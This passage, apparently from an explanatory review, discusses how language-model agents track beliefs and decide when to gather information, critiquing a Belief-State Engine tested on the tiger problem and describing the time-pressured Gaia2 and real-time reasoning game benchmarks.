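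This has a theoretical advantage. A language model may respond differently to two logs that support exactly the same belief but are worded differently. If the model is given only the belief, its choice cannot depend on the log's wording. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that such an agent fits the standard theory of POMDPs. The proof implies that the language model will choose on the basis of the right information if the program's dynamics and sensor models are correct, but not that it will choose well.

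Their main test is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues also used in 1998. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening subtracts one point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points on average. If two sounds place the tiger behind the same door, the other door is 97% likely to be safe, and opening it earns about 6.7 points on average.

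Each agent used GPT-4o and began with one sound. One received only the newest sound, and another wrote its own summary of its beliefs in ordinary language:

| Agent | Opened the safe door | Extra listens on average | Mean score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest sound only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Beliefs in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) |

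Only the agent with explicit probabilities listened again before choosing. The proposal is meant to produce this behaviour, but the evidence that it improves results is weak. The intervals overlap, and all three include zero, although the text says the last interval does not. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same system again in another comparison, it opened the safe door in 21 of 25 games (84%), close to the other two agents' 80%.

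The paper's summary also mentions six comparison agents and a repetition with an openly available model, but the results cover only two of those agents and no repetition. One of the omitted agents was the kind with a growing log, which is the design the Belief-State Engine is supposed to replace, so the experiment does not compare the two.

In a harder task, the agents had to find weaknesses in a simulated network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. The agent that kept its beliefs in words had the highest average score, 7.9, compared with −2.8 for the Belief-State Engine and −5.4 for the agent without beliefs. These differences were too small relative to the variation between runs to rank the agents.

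Neither test involves information that goes out of date. The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, and the computers stay vulnerable or secure throughout, so the prediction half of the belief update had no effect. When the researchers removed it, the tiger agent opened the safe door in 23 of 25 games. An earlier version of their paper omitted this half by mistake, and neither test could have revealed the error. In a building where doors open and close, the same omission would make the robot treat an hour-old observation as new.

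The model's instruction is also to choose the action with the best immediate expected reward, but to judge whether a look is worthwhile, the model would have to weigh what it could do afterward. The instruction happens to work in the tiger problem, because listening loses one point, while opening a door too early loses an expected 6.5. Under the same instruction, a delivery robot that counts each minute as a loss would look at door 7 forever, since a one-minute look always takes less time than a five-minute drive.

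A full list of probabilities also soon becomes too long to read, since a list for six computers already has 64 lines. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest showing the model only the most probable states, which saves space but may leave out the computer or door that matters.

### Tests in which the world does not wait

Most tests of language-model agents pause while the model computes, so longer thinking can only help or waste computing power. In September 2025 Meta released Gaia2, a test without this pause. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with email, calendar, messaging and other apps. While it thinks, time passes and other people send messages and make changes. In one task it has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

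GPT-5 with long reasoning scored best overall, completing 42% of the tasks, but it failed on those with tight time limits. When the researchers stopped the clock during its computation, it completed about a third of these time-limited tasks, so it could evidently work out what to do on those, but not soon enough. Kimi K2, the best of the openly available models, completed 21% of all tasks. Both models have since had several successors, so the scores are better evidence for the effect of delay than for what agents can do now.

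Deciding when to look is easier in Gaia2 because the phone announces many events, such as new messages, so the agent does not have to keep checking for them. A designer can reduce these announcements, and the agent must then open the apps to find changes that are no longer announced. This setting is closer to the situation of a robot that gets no signal when a door closes.

Wen, Ye and colleagues studied the effect of thinking time more directly in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025). Their agents play three games: crossing a road with moving cars, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The game advances each time the model produces a fixed amount of text, so a long chain of reasoning takes several moves. One kind of agent gives a short answer at every move. Another reasons at length and then carries out its plan, which may be based on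 a position that has since changed.

Neither approach was best throughout. Short answers were quick but often missed consequences several moves ahead, while long reasoning lost its advantage as the game sped up. A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent would choose correctly 60% of the time without thinking, and each minute of thought halves its remaining chance of error. Suppose also that any relevant change during that time makes the decision useless. Its chance of success depends on how often such changes occur:

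| Minutes of thought | One change every 10 minutes | One change every 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 72% | 79% |
| 2 | 74% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% |

In the faster world, five minutes of thought are no better than none, and ten are much worse. The Tileworld experiments showed a similar dependence on the rate of change, using agents that planned far more simply.

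Wen and colleagues' remedy, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of reasoning at once. One process works on a longer plan while a second gives a quick answer at every move, based on the current state of the game. The second process can read the first one's unfinished reasoning and use whatever still applies. The combination did better than either process alone as the games became harder and faster. But the quick process always receives the current state, so it can detect when the plan no longer fits. An agent that has to open an app or drive to a door to check the current state would first have to decide whether to interrupt its work to do so.
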